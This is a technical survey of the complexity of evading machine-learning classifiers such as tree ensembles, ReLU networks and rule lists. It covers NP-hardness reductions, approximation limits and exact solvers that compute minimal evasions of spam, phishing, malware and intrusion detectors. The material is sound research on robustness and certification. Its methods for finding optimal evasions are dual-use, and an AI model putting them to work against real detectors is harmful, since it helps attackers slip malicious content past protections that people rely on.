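A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the answers down to a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees and compares the total with a threshold. Kantchelian and colleagues reduce 3-SAT to evading such an ensemble, using a construction short enough to carry out by hand.

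The ensemble has one tree per clause. The tree for clause 2 above, "(not p) or q or r", works like this:

- It tests whether p > 0.5. If not, the clause is true and the tree returns +1.
- Otherwise it tests whether q > 0.5. If so, it returns +1.
- Otherwise it tests whether r > 0.5. If so, it returns +1.
- If all three parts of the clause are false, it returns −4, which is minus the number of clauses.

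The attacker must turn a negative score into a positive one. One false clause is enough to keep the score negative, because its tree contributes −4 and the other trees together add at most +3. Changing the sign of every leaf gives the more familiar task of lowering a score.

| Features switched on | False clause | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | −1 |
| p only | 2 | −1 |
| q only | 3 | −1 |
| r only | 4 | −1 |
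| any two, or all three | none | +4 |

For a formula with m clauses, the ensemble's score is m if the input satisfies the formula and at most −1 otherwise. The ensemble has three tests per clause, so it takes little longer to write down than the formula. An algorithm that could find an evasion of any tree ensemble in polynomial time would therefore also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The choice of distance measure doesn't matter, because finding any evasion is already hard, however far it is from the original input.

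An attacker who tries one flip at a time on the example gets no guidance, since all three single flips leave the score at −1. Adding the other four possible clauses on three variables makes the formula unsatisfiable. The ensemble then gives every input a score of −1, but an attacker can't tell this by examining any single tree.

For tree ensembles, unlike for the convex scores above, the problem is no easier with real-valued features. Every test compares a feature with 0.5, so a value of 0.7 has the same effect as 1, and Kantchelian and colleagues state their result for real-valued features.

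### Why no approximation ratio is possible

The knapsack problem in the linear case is also NP-hard, but an attacker can get within 1% of the minimum cost in polynomial time. This is possible because finding some evasion is easy and only minimizing its cost is hard.

An algorithm with any approximation ratio, however large, must return an evasion whenever one exists. For the tree ensemble built from a formula, finding an evasion means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any approximation ratio for the minimal evasion cost of tree ensembles. The same is true for the convex score (a·x − t)², although the hard instances there need weights with many digits.

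The problem remains hard even when the attacker already knows of some evasion, as real attackers nearly always do, such as copying a legitimate message word for word. Suppose the formula has 100 variables, and we add 100,000 features that are all off and a very deep tree that returns a large positive number only if all the new features are on. The attacker can now always evade the classifier with 100,000 flips. If the formula is satisfiable, at most 100 flips are enough. An algorithm with an approximation ratio below 1,000 would then have to return an evasion with fewer than 100,000 flips, so its answer would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. Adding more features rules out larger ratios in the same way.

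### Neural networks

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. One hidden layer is enough to encode 3-SAT. For each clause, a hidden unit computes

max(0, 1 − number of true parts),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output adds up these units, and the network flags the input if the sum exceeds 1/2. With on/off features, an evasion exists only if the formula is satisfiable.

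This network still has the weakness of the linear filters, because an input with every feature at 1/2 gets through. Two more hidden units per feature close the loophole by adding the term

x − max(0, 2x − 1)

to the score. The term equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x beyond it, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1 and acts as a charge for being in between. Suppose a fractional input still keeps the total at 1/2 or below. Rounding each feature to the nearer of 0 and 1 lowers the count for a clause by at most the charges its features paid. The shortfall of the clause and these charges together are at most 1/2, so the count after rounding is at least 1/2. It is also a whole number, so it is at least 1, and the rounded input satisfies every clause. The network is therefore hard to evade with continuous inputs as well.

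Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether some input in a given range can drive a ReLU network's output into a given range is NP-complete. For on/off features, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), by Pablo Barceló, Mikaël Monet and colleagues, studies the minimum change required, which is the minimal evasion cost under Hamming distance. It shows that deciding whether k flips are enough is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The same problem takes polynomial time for a network with no hidden layer, which is a linear classifier, as the sorting method suggests.

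### How far can the score fall? The maximum cut problem

The budget form leaves more room for approximation. An attacker who cannot find the largest possible drop in the score may still be able to guarantee a fixed fraction of it. For scores with pairwise terms, results on maximum cut, a graph problem, imply how large that fraction can be. These results come from the theory of algorithms, not the evasion literature, and can be translated to evasion with algebra.

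A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. The maximum cut problem is to divide the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run from one group to the other. Give each point an on/off feature that records its group. The line between points i and j crosses between the groups when xᵢ + xⱼ − 2xᵢxⱼ equals 1, so the number of lines that do not cross is

f(x) = Σ (1 − xᵢ − xⱼ + 2xᵢxⱼ), summed over all lines.

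In a spam filter with this score, each word lowers the score on its own, but certain pairs of words raise it when they appear together. An empty message's score is the number of lines in the graph. With no limit on the number of flips, the most an attacker can reduce the score by is the size of the maximum cut. Allowing fractional feature values would not let the attacker reduce it further. The score is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed, so the attacker can move fractional features to 0 or 1 one at a time without raising it.

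Putting each point in a random group cuts half the lines on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees about 0.878 of the maximum on average. It works in two stages:

1. Replace each on/off feature with an arrow of length 1 that may point in any direction in a space of many dimensions. A line between two points whose arrows are at an angle θ earns a credit of (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 1 if the arrows point in opposite directions and 0 if they coincide. A computer can find the arrows with the largest total credit to any precision in polynomial time. This is a relaxation, so the total is at least as large as the maximum cut.
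2. Slice the space in half at random through the origin, and group the points according to the side on which their arrows fall. The slice separates two arrows with probability θ/180°.

If five words are arranged in a ring, each linked to its two neighbours, at most 4 of the 5 lines can be cut because the ring is odd, so the lowest possible score is 1. In the relaxation, the best arrows for neighbouring words are 144° apart. Each line has a credit of about 0.905, for a total of 4.52. The slice separates neighbours with probability 0.8, so it cuts 4 lines on average, which is the maximum. The ratio of 4 to 4.52 is 0.884. The ratio is lowest at an angle of about 134°, where the chance of separation is 0.742 and the credit is 0.845, giving 0.878.

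For three decades it was unknown whether a better guarantee was possible. Johan Håstad's work in the 1990s led to a proof that guaranteeing more than 16/17 of the maximum cut, about 0.941, is NP-hard, but this left the range between 0.878 and 0.941 open. In the 2000s Subhash Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that guaranteeing any share above 0.878 is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot had proposed in 2002, is true. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of many colours, and each rule links two variables so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which at most a few can.

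Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a weaker version of the Unique Games Conjecture, the 2-to-2 Games Theorem, in 2018. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the full conjecture, with a version formalized in the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). So for scores with pairwise terms, no polynomial-time attack can guarantee more than about 0.878 of the largest possible fall unless P = NP. For the filter, it is NP-hard to distinguish a score that an attacker can lower by 84% from one that no attacker can lower by more than 75%.

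The positive half of the result assumes an unlimited number of flips, and its guarantee does not carry over unchanged when a budget limits them. Even if an attacker achieves a large share of the best possible drop in score, the score may remain just above the threshold, where the classifier still flags the input.

### Trained models are not worst cases

These reductions use classifiers built to be difficult, which no learning algorithm is likely to produce. Examples are an ensemble in which each tree has one huge negative leaf and +1 at every other leaf, and a filter with thirty-digit weights that accepts only one exact total. Kantchelian and colleagues trained tree ensembles to recognise handwritten digits and computed optimal evasions in acceptable time with an integer program. The ensembles were as accurate as their competitors but consistently the easiest to evade of the models tested,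 including linear ones. A class of models can therefore contain very hard instances even though small changes are enough to evade the members that people train.

The reductions also need evasions that take many flips. If two flips are enough, an attacker with 1,000 features has only 499,500 pairs to try, whatever the classifier. This was the case for the phishing detectors that Allagan and colleagues tested, where the median minimal evasion took two units of effort. The search becomes long when the minimal effort is higher, and NP-hardness does not make it higher.

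A cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key, so a proof that some keys are hard to break would be of little use. The NP-hardness of evasion likewise concerns only the worst cases, so a defender cannot rely on it for protection.

For a defender, certifying that a tree ensemble or a ReLU network has no evasion amounts, in the worst case, to proving that a Boolean formula has no solution. Unless NP equals coNP (the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check), some robust classifiers have no short proof of robustness.

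## Which other classifiers can be evaded optimally in polynomial time?

Some nonlinear classifiers can also be evaded optimally in polynomial time, either because an input can get past them in only a short list of ways or because they split into parts that use different features. Many of the results come from research on counterfactual explanations, which tell someone, such as a rejected loan applicant, the smallest change that would have altered an automated decision. When features are binary and every feature change counts equally, finding that change is the same problem as finding the optimal evasion. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys the complexity results and finds the problem hard for ensembles and for most single models. The main exceptions are decision trees, decision diagrams and monotone classifiers,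 which a later section covers.

### Single rules and lists of rules

The simplest case is a conjunction, a classifier that flags an input only if it meets all of several conditions. Suppose a filter flags messages that contain "prize" and "click" but not "meeting". Breaking any one condition gets the message through, so the attacker can check each condition once and break the one with the lowest cost. At the costs in the opening example, deleting "click" or adding "meeting" costs 1 and deleting "prize" costs 5.

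Lowd and Meek point out that an attacker who does not know the rule can find it with one query per feature. The attacker starts from a flagged message and flips each feature in turn, restoring it before trying the next. If a flip gets the message through, the feature's original value is one of the rule's conditions.

If any one of several words is enough to trigger the filter, the attacker has to delete all of them. The problem becomes hard when a filter has several rules of several words each and flags a message that meets any of them. For example, if the rules are "prize and free", "free and click" and "click and offer", and a message contains all four words, the attacker can break all three rules by deleting "free" and "click". When every rule has two words, finding the fewest words to delete is the same as finding the fewest points of a graph that touch every line. This is the vertex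 cover problem, which is NP-hard. Lowd and Meek show that an attacker can learn such rules with polynomially many queries if the number of words per rule is fixed. But they count only queries, not computing time, and find the best evasion afterwards by brute force.

### A single decision tree

Suppose the filter is a single decision tree, and the message is again the one that contains "prize", "free" and "click" but not "meeting" or "regards". The tree has four benign leaves, and a message that reaches any other leaf is flagged.

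| Path to the benign leaf | Flips the message needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "prize", "free" and "meeting" present | add "meeting" | 1 |
| "prize" present, "free" and "click" absent | delete "free" and "click" | 2 |
| "prize" absent, "click" and "regards" present | delete "prize", add "regards" | 6 |
| "prize" and "click" absent | delete "prize" and "click" | 6 |

The minimal evasion cost is the smallest number in the last column. A program can find it by going through the whole tree once, adding the cost of a flip whenever it takes a branch that the message would not take. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended this method to real-valued features and all the usual distances. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) made the method faster by keeping a running total, so the time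 grows only with the number of nodes in the tree.

The method works because every input reaches exactly one leaf, and a tree cannot have more leaves than nodes. The ensembles in the 3-SAT reduction also consist of small trees, but the attacker has to find a single input that reaches a suitable leaf in every tree.

Evading a shallow tree also takes few flips. If a tree of depth 6 has a benign leaf, six flips are enough to reach it.

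### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram works like a tree, except that different branches can lead to the same later test. This can make it far smaller. Consider a filter that flags a message if it contains at least 10 of 20 listed words. A diagram only has to keep track of how many words it has found present and absent so far, which takes 110 tests. The smallest decision tree for the same filter has 352,716 leaves. (Sorting also solves this case, because the filter is linear, but diagrams can represent filters that are not.)

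Let m(u) be the lowest cost of getting from test u to a benign leaf. It is zero at a benign leaf and infinite at a flagged one. If test u looks at feature i, and flipping that feature costs aᵢ, then

m(u) = min [ m(branch that matches the input), aᵢ + m(other branch) ].

A program can compute the minimal evasion cost by working from the leaves up to the root, evaluating each test once. This is a shortest-path calculation in which a branch that matches the input has length zero and any other branch has a length equal to the cost of flipping its feature. Barceló and colleagues prove that it takes linear time when all flips have the same cost, and the argument also works for unequal costs.

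The recursion is correct only for free binary decision diagrams, in which no path tests the same feature twice. In any other diagram, the shortest route might require "prize" to be present at one test and absent at a later one. Allowing repeated tests makes the problem NP-hard, because a diagram can then check the clauses of a 3-SAT formula one after another and flag the input at the first false clause, so that only an input satisfying the whole formula avoids being flagged.

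### Sums of one-split trees

A decision stump is a tree with a single test. A stump that returns 2 if "free" is present and −1 if it is absent computes −1 + 3x, where x is the feature for "free". With on/off features, a sum of stumps is a constant plus one weight per feature, which is a linear classifier. The attacker can sort the flips if they all cost the same, or use the knapsack methods if they don't.

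With real-valued features, several stumps can test the same feature at different thresholds, and the difficulty depends on the distance. Wang and colleagues worked out which distances are easy:

- For L0, the attacker computes the largest fall in score that each feature can produce at any value, sorts the features by it and changes the top ones.
- For L∞, each feature can move by the full limit whatever the others do, so the attacker picks the worst value for each one separately. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, compute the exact worst case this way.
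- For L1, L2 and every other distance between L0 and L∞, the problem is NP-complete. The distance to a threshold acts as a price, and Wang and colleagues choose the thresholds so that these prices encode a knapsack problem.

The NP-completeness proof does not apply to on/off features with equal costs, because every threshold is then one flip away.

Optimally evading an ensemble of decision trees is hard even when the features are binary and each tree has only two levels of tests. A tree that tests feature i and then feature j can return 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they differ. If each feature represents a vertex of a graph, the sum of one such tree per edge is the number of edges left uncut in the maximum cut problem. Deciding whether any input brings that sum down to a given threshold is NP-hard.

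### Ensembles whose trees do not interact

Attacks on different trees can conflict. In an example from Calzavara and colleagues, a feature has the value 11 and the attacker can change it by up to 2. One tree misclassifies the input if the value is at most 10, and another does if it is above 12, so the attacker can cause either mistake but not both.

Their large-spread condition rules out such conflicts. If the attacker can move each feature by at most k, any two trees that test the same feature must use thresholds more than 2k apart. The values within reach span only 2k, so the attacker can move a feature across thresholds in at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore change different features, and the attacker can combine them without one undoing another.

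For an ensemble of m trees that decides by majority vote, with m odd, this gives a short algorithm:

1. For each tree, find the lowest cost of making it vote for the wrong class.
2. Sort these costs.
3. Add up the lowest (m + 1)/2 of them, which is just enough for a majority.

If three trees share no features and take 1, 2 and 4 flips to fool, the attacker can fool a majority with 3 flips by attacking the first two. For an ensemble of m trees with N nodes in total, the running time grows as N + m log m. If the trees shared features, the minimum could be lower than 3 because one flip might fool two trees, or higher because two attacks might need opposite values of the same feature.

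The condition is much stricter for on/off features. As Kantchelian and colleagues note, all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equivalent for such a feature, so a flip crosses all of them. To meet the condition, no two trees can test the same feature. This restriction also applies to real-valued features if the attacker's budget is a Hamming distance, because the attacker can then move a chosen feature as far as necessary. An ensemble of 101 trees on 1,000 words would have fewer than ten words per tree on average, and it could capture interactions only between words in the same tree.

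The restriction can reduce accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues found that every pair of trees in ordinary random forests broke the condition, because the trees reuse a few important features. Their training method therefore selects trees with little overlap and pushes the remaining thresholds apart. The table compares ensembles of 101 trees of depth 6 under attacks with a limited L∞ distance, and its ranges cover three values of that limit.

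| Task | Accuracy, ordinary forest | Accuracy, large-spread ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2 or 6 (MNIST) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| T-shirt or dress (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.96 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Web spam (Webspam) | 0.94 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Malware (REWEMA) | 0.98 | 0.88–0.89 |

On the malware data, the large-spread ensemble still did better under attack than the ordinary forest. At the largest limit on the attacker, it classified 88% of inputs correctly whatever the attacker did, compared with 78% for the forest.

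Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, extended the idea to boosted ensembles, which add up scores instead of counting votes. The attacker now has to weigh how far each leaf lowers the score against how many flips it takes to reach. Let M(i, q) be the largest fall in the score from at most q flips in the first i trees. Then

M(i, q) = maximum over the leaves of tree i of [ M(i − 1, q − flips to reach the leaf) + fall at that leaf ].

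One option for each tree is to keep the leaf that the input already reaches, which requires no flips and leaves the score unchanged. This is Dalvi and colleagues' dynamic program, except that it chooses a leaf for each tree instead of a value for each feature.

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues call the algorithm pseudo-polynomial and state that the problem is NP-hard for Hamming distance. Their proof does not establish this, because it represents a number s by s features. A thirty-digit number would need about 10³⁰ features, so the reduction does not take polynomial time. The budget q never has to exceed the number of features, so the algorithm is polynomial for Hamming distance. With unequal flip costs, the problem is weakly NP-hard, because the special case in which every tree has one split is a linear classifier, and evading that is a knapsack problem.

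In their tests with Hamming budgets, forbidding shared features altogether lowered accuracy from 0.99 to 0.96 on Webspam and from 0.97 to 0.96 on Fashion-MNIST, and left it at 0.99 on MNIST. On Webspam, the restricted model was certifiably correct on 91% of inputs when one feature could be changed and on 79% when three could. For the ordinary model, an integer program with a 10-second limit per input ran out of time on more than 90% of inputs. These datasets have numerical features, each of which can carry more information than an on/off feature, so the loss of accuracy might be larger on a bag of words.

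### Few trees or few flips

Optimal evasion is still feasible when trees share features if the ensemble has very few trees. The attacker tries every combination of one leaf per tree, discards those whose paths contradict each other, and counts the flips each remaining combination needs. Three trees with 64 leaves each give 262,144 combinations, but 100 such trees give about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that most explanation problems for tree ensembles take polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. Fixing the number of models does not help with ensembles of linear models, because the subset-sum reduction needs only two linear filters.

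If only a few flips are allowed, exhaustive search can find the best evasion of any classifier, even one that reveals only its decisions. Trying every set of k flips among n features takes on the order of nᵏ evaluations for a fixed k. With 1,000 features, there are 166,167,000 sets of 3 flips, and testing them all takes just under three minutes at a million evaluations per second. Four flips take about 11.5 hours and five take about 95 days. Ten are infeasible, as the first section showed.

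For some classifiers, the attacker can find the best evasion without a search time that has k as the exponent of n. Suppose a filter blocks any message that contains both words of a two-word rule. While the message still triggers a rule, the attacker must delete one of that rule's two words. Trying both options at each step, for up to k deletions, creates at most 2ᵏ branches. For ten deletions that is 1,024, regardless of the size of the filter's vocabulary. With r conditions per rule, there are at most rᵏ branches.

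A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if, as here, the budget affects the running time only through a separate factor and not through the exponent of n. Problems that are W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard probably have no such algorithm. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the fewest flips is W[2]-hard for lists of rules when the rules can be of any length. The 2024 paper of the same title proves W[1]-hardness for majority votes of decision trees, even if every tree has a constant size. So a limit of ten flips probably does not make the problem easy for these classifiers when they have thousands of features. Barceló and colleagues found that, under a standard assumption about similar complexity classes, the problem is harder for ReLU networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, if the weights have few digits.

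### Easy and hard cases

Recent results on more general classifiers are mostly negative. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that most of the kinds of counterfactual explanation it defines are NP-hard to find when the classifier is an arbitrary Boolean formula. Artelt and colleagues prove that the penalty form is hard even to approximate for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by its most similar training examples.

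The table covers white-box attacks. Features are on/off except where it says otherwise.

| Classifier | Cost model | Difficulty of finding the best evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | any cost per flip | linear time |
| Linear classifier or sum of stumps | equal costs | polynomial, by sorting |
| Linear classifier or sum of stumps | unequal costs | weakly NP-hard, with approximation as close as desired |
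| Sum of stumps, real-valued features | L0 or L∞ | polynomial |
| Sum of stumps, real-valued features | L1 or L2 | NP-hard |
| Single decision tree | any cost per flip | linear time |
| Free binary decision diagram | any cost per flip | linear time |
| Diagram that repeats tests | any | NP-hard, even to find any evasion |
| Majority vote of trees with no shared features | any cost per flip | polynomial |
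| Sum of trees with no shared features | equal costs | polynomial |
| Sum of trees with no shared features | unequal costs | weakly NP-hard |
| Fixed number of trees that share features | any cost per flip | polynomial, with the number of trees in the exponent |
| Any number of trees with two or more levels that share features | any | NP-hard, even to find any evasion |
| List of rules with at most r conditions each | at most k flips | about rᵏ times the length of the list |
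| List of rules of any length | at most k flips | W[2]-hard |
| ReLU network with one hidden layer | any | NP-hard, even to find any evasion |
| Any classifier | at most k flips | about nᵏ evaluations |

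## Can hard instances still be solved exactly at realistic sizes?

NP-hardness doesn't determine how long a solver takes on a particular trained classifier. For ensembles of about a hundred trees, solvers now often find the best evasion in a few seconds. Neural networks with on/off neurons can already be hard to solve exactly at a few hundred neurons per layer, and models hardened against attack can take far longer than ordinary ones.

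### A tree ensemble as an integer program

As an invented example, a filter made of two small trees adds the values of the two leaves a message reaches and flags the message if the total is above 0.

| Leaf | Tree | A message reaches it if | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | "free" and "click" are present | +2 |
| B | 1 | "free" is present, "click" is absent | −2 |
| C | 1 | "free" is absent | +1 |
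| D | 2 | "free" is present | +3 |
| E | 2 | "free" is absent, "meeting" is present | −3 |
| F | 2 | "free" and "meeting" are absent | +2 |

The message contains "free" and "click" but not "meeting", so it reaches A and D and scores 5. Each flip costs 1. Kantchelian and colleagues turn such a problem into an integer program in five steps:

1. Every test becomes an on/off variable, the predicate variable. With on/off features, one variable per word is enough, however many trees test it. Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are 1 if the changed message contains "free", "click" and "meeting". A real-valued feature needs one variable per threshold, plus constraints that keep them in order, because a value below 3 is also below 5.
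2. Every leaf gets a variable, named here after the leaf, which is 1 if the message reaches it and 0 otherwise.
3. Consistency constraints tie leaves to words. Each tree has one active leaf, so A + B + C = 1 and D + E + F = 1. At the top of each tree, the active leaf lies on the "free" side exactly when "free" is present, so A + B = p₁ and D = p₁. Lower tests matter only if the message gets that far, so they need inequalities: A ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − B and E ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − F.
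4. The label constraint requires the total to escape the flag: 2A − 2B + C + 3D − 3E + 2F ≤ 0.
5. The objective counts the flips: minimise (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + p₃.

The two trees interact because both use p₁. The lowest leaves, B and E, add up to −5, but they can't be reached together because B requires "free" to be present and E requires it to be absent. The attainable totals are 5, 1, 3 and −2. Only −2 evades, and reaching it takes two flips, deleting "free" and adding "meeting". An attacker who always makes the best single flip would delete "click" first and reach a score of 1, which no further single flip lowers.

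A solver finds the optimum by branch and bound. It first lets every variable take fractional values, which turns the program into a linear one that it can solve quickly. In the example, the best fractional message contains two thirds of "free", a third of "click" and a third of "meeting", for a total of 1.33 changes. The solver then splits the problem on a fractional variable. If "free" stays, even the fractional program has no solution. If "free" is removed, the fractional minimum rises to 1.6 changes, with "meeting" at 0.6. Splitting on "meeting" leaves one possible message, which takes 2 changes.

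The solver discards a branch whenever the branch's fractional minimum is no better than the best evasion found so far. Its speed therefore depends on how close the fractional minimum is to the true minimum. It also helps that the solver never needs to split on the leaf variables, because once the predicate variables are whole numbers, the constraints force the leaf variables to be whole too. An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 has up to 16,000 leaves, but if it tests 784 on/off features, the solver has at most 784 variables to split on.

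### Solving times for trained ensembles

Kantchelian and colleagues found that tree ensembles were the easiest models to evade under all four distances they used. They tested the models on 100 grey-scale images of 784 pixels, where the task was to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. The commercial solver Gurobi found optimal evasions for a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 and a random forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. The researchers had only heuristic attacks for the neural network and one kind of SVM, so those two models may be easier to evade than they looked. The comparison between the ensembles and the linear models uses exact minima for both.

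Kantchelian and colleagues also hardened a boosted ensemble by adding altered images, with up to 28 changed pixels each, in every training round. The solver had not finished on this model after a day on a six-core machine, so they used the best evasion it had found after an hour when started from a heuristic solution. By that measure, the hardened model was the most robust of all in Hamming distance, but it was easier to evade than the original under the other three distances.

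Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, timed the same program on boosted ensembles for nine tasks and proposed a faster alternative, the clique method. It treats every leaf as a point and joins two leaves of different trees with a line if some input reaches both. In the example, lines join A and B to D, and C to E and F. In an ensemble of K trees, the K leaves that an input reaches form a clique, a set of points that are all joined to one another. Conversely, some input reaches all the leaves in any clique of K leaves, because leaves conflict only when two of them require contradictory values of the same feature. The worst case is therefore the clique of K leaves whose values have the most damaging total.

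Listing all the cliques amounts to the search over combinations of leaves from the previous section, which takes time on the order of nᴷ for K trees of at most n leaves. Chen and colleagues add that with d features the time is also at most on the order of (2Kn)ᵈ, so the problem takes polynomial time for a fixed number of real-valued features. This bound adds little for on/off features, since an attacker with 20 of them could try all 1,048,576 inputs.

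Realistic ensembles have too many cliques to list. Chen and colleagues therefore merge the trees in groups of two to four, list the cliques within each group, and add up the worst value from every group. Because this ignores conflicts between groups, the sum may overstate but never understate what the attacker can do, so it gives a certified lower bound on the minimal change. In the two-tree example, merging raises the bound from −5, which no input can reach, to the true value of −2.

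| Task | Integer program, time per input | Clique bound, time per input | Clique bound as a share of the exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 99% |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 23 s | 0.6 s | 81% |
| Web spam | 47 s | 0.4 s | 66% |
| All ten handwritten digits | 367 s | 5.1 s | 100% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 68 min | 1.3 s | 79% |

Allowing fractional values in the integer program saved little time and gave much worse bounds. On HIGGS, this relaxed version took 50 minutes, and its bound was an eighth of the true minimum.

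All these tests limited the largest change to any feature, the L∞ distance. The clique method needs this kind of limit because it lets each feature change independently. A Hamming budget limits how many features change, so the features are no longer independent. Suppose three leaves in three trees each need a different flip and the budget is two. An input can reach any two of these leaves but not all three, so the search has to count flips as well as check for conflicts.

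### Faster solvers for tree ensembles

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) also searches the graph of leaves, using a tool called Veritas that chooses which leaf to add next with a heuristic. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) compared Veritas with Kantchelian's integer program on ten datasets with 33 to 784 features, attacking 10,000 inputs each time. On boosted trees, the integer program took between 7.7 minutes and 3.7 hours for the whole batch, and Veritas took between 6 seconds and 12 minutes. Random forests were harder. The integer program hit a six-hour limit on six of the ten datasets, while Veritas took 1 minute to 3 hours.

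Cascioli and colleagues also noticed that attacks on one model keep changing the same features. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the evasions, a pattern similar to the one in the phishing detectors that Allagan and colleagues tested. So they attack a few hundred inputs first and count which features change. For the remaining inputs, they freeze the other features, on average 81% of the total, and remove every branch that the frozen values make unreachable. Attacks on the smaller ensemble were up to 36 times faster.

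An evasion of the cut-down ensemble always works on the full one. If the search finds none, an evasion that uses a frozen feature may still exist, which happened for 6.4% of inputs on average. Running the full search whenever the reduced one finds nothing restores the guarantee, and the attack is still up to about seven times faster. The shortcut is better suited to checking whether an evasion exists within a budget than to finding the minimal evasion cost, because the lowest-cost evasion using only the unfrozen features may not be the lowest-cost overall.

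That yes/no question is often easier than finding the smallest change. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that, in general, fixing the size of the change turns an optimisation problem into a feasibility problem, which is potentially much easier.

Research on counterfactual explanations has improved the exact search for the minimum. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) presents an integer program that uses exponentially fewer binary variables for the branch choices than two earlier programs. The number of terms in its constraints grows linearly with the number of tests in the ensemble, while in a more direct formulation it would grow quadratically.

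Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, replaced linear inequalities with constraint programming. A constraint solver tracks the possible values of each variable and removes those that contradict a constraint. If it tries keeping "free" in the two-tree example, it removes C, E and F. The remaining totals are 5 and 1, so it abandons the attempt without solving a linear program. The table gives median times to a proven optimum for random forests of 100 trees, where each tree is up to five levels deep and contributes a numerical score.

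| Dataset | Features | Constraint programming | Parmentier and Vidal's integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student performance | 13 binary, 13 ordinal, 4 categorical | 1.4 s | 5.8 s |
| Phishing | 22 binary, 8 ordinal | 2.1 s | 6.8 s |
| Adult (census) | 2 binary, 3 ordinal, 4 categorical, 2 numerical | 4.6 s | 10.3 s |
| Online news | 2 binary, 6 ordinal, 2 categorical, 37 numerical | 6.3 s | 41.9 s |
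| Spambase | 57 numerical | 11.6 s | 61.9 s |

At this size, both methods solved more than 99% of the inputs within 15 minutes. Datasets with mostly discrete features were among the quickest to solve. This is consistent with the structure of the program, in which an on/off feature has one threshold and a numerical feature may have dozens.

For ensembles in which each tree casts a plain vote, a third kind of solver, MaxSAT, did best. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy one list of conditions and may break those on a second list for a penalty. Here the first list describes the trees and the required majority, and the second has one condition per feature, that it keeps its original value. Vote counts are easy to encode this way, but numerical leaf scores need very large encodings, and the advantage disappears. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*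 (2026) gives the same advice on which solver to choose.

Exact solutions are worth a few seconds of computation because heuristics can return much larger changes than necessary. Khouna and colleagues cite comparisons in which heuristics for tree ensembles returned changes more than ten times the minimum size.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, used Kantchelian's program to check a surprising result. Two tree ensembles still detected more than 99% of the malicious traffic that a query-based attack had altered, possibly because the attack was weak. Across all runs, the exact search found only 55 evasions that worked on the real models. The study concludes that the ensembles are robust "in an exact sense". This is a little too strong, because 49 cases stayed undecided, some because time ran out and others because the solver's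 answer failed to evade the real model. A solver that computes with rounded numbers can return a point on the wrong side of a threshold, so it is worth running every solution through the classifier.

### Binarised neural networks

A binarised network is a neural network built to run on small devices. Each hidden neuron receives inputs of +1 or −1, multiplies them by weights of +1 or −1, and outputs +1 if the sum is at least zero and −1 otherwise. In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) wrote the budget form of evasion for such networks as an integer program that maximises the target class's score minus the current class's score, subject to a limit on the change to each pixel.

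The program has one on/off variable h for every hidden neuron. If a is the neuron's sum, which must lie between a lowest value L and a highest value U, two constraints link them:

a ≤ U·h and a ≥ L·(1 − h).

The first constraint keeps the sum at or below zero when h = 0, and the second keeps it at or above zero when h = 1. Constraints that multiply an on/off variable by a large constant are called big-M constraints, and they make poor relaxations. For example, a neuron with 100 inputs has a sum between −100 and 100. If the sum is 10, the neuron's true output corresponds to h = 1, but the relaxation, which allows fractional h, accepts any value from 0.1 to 1. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the solver's bounds are loose until it has split on many neurons. Kantchelian's program for trees avoids big-M constraints.

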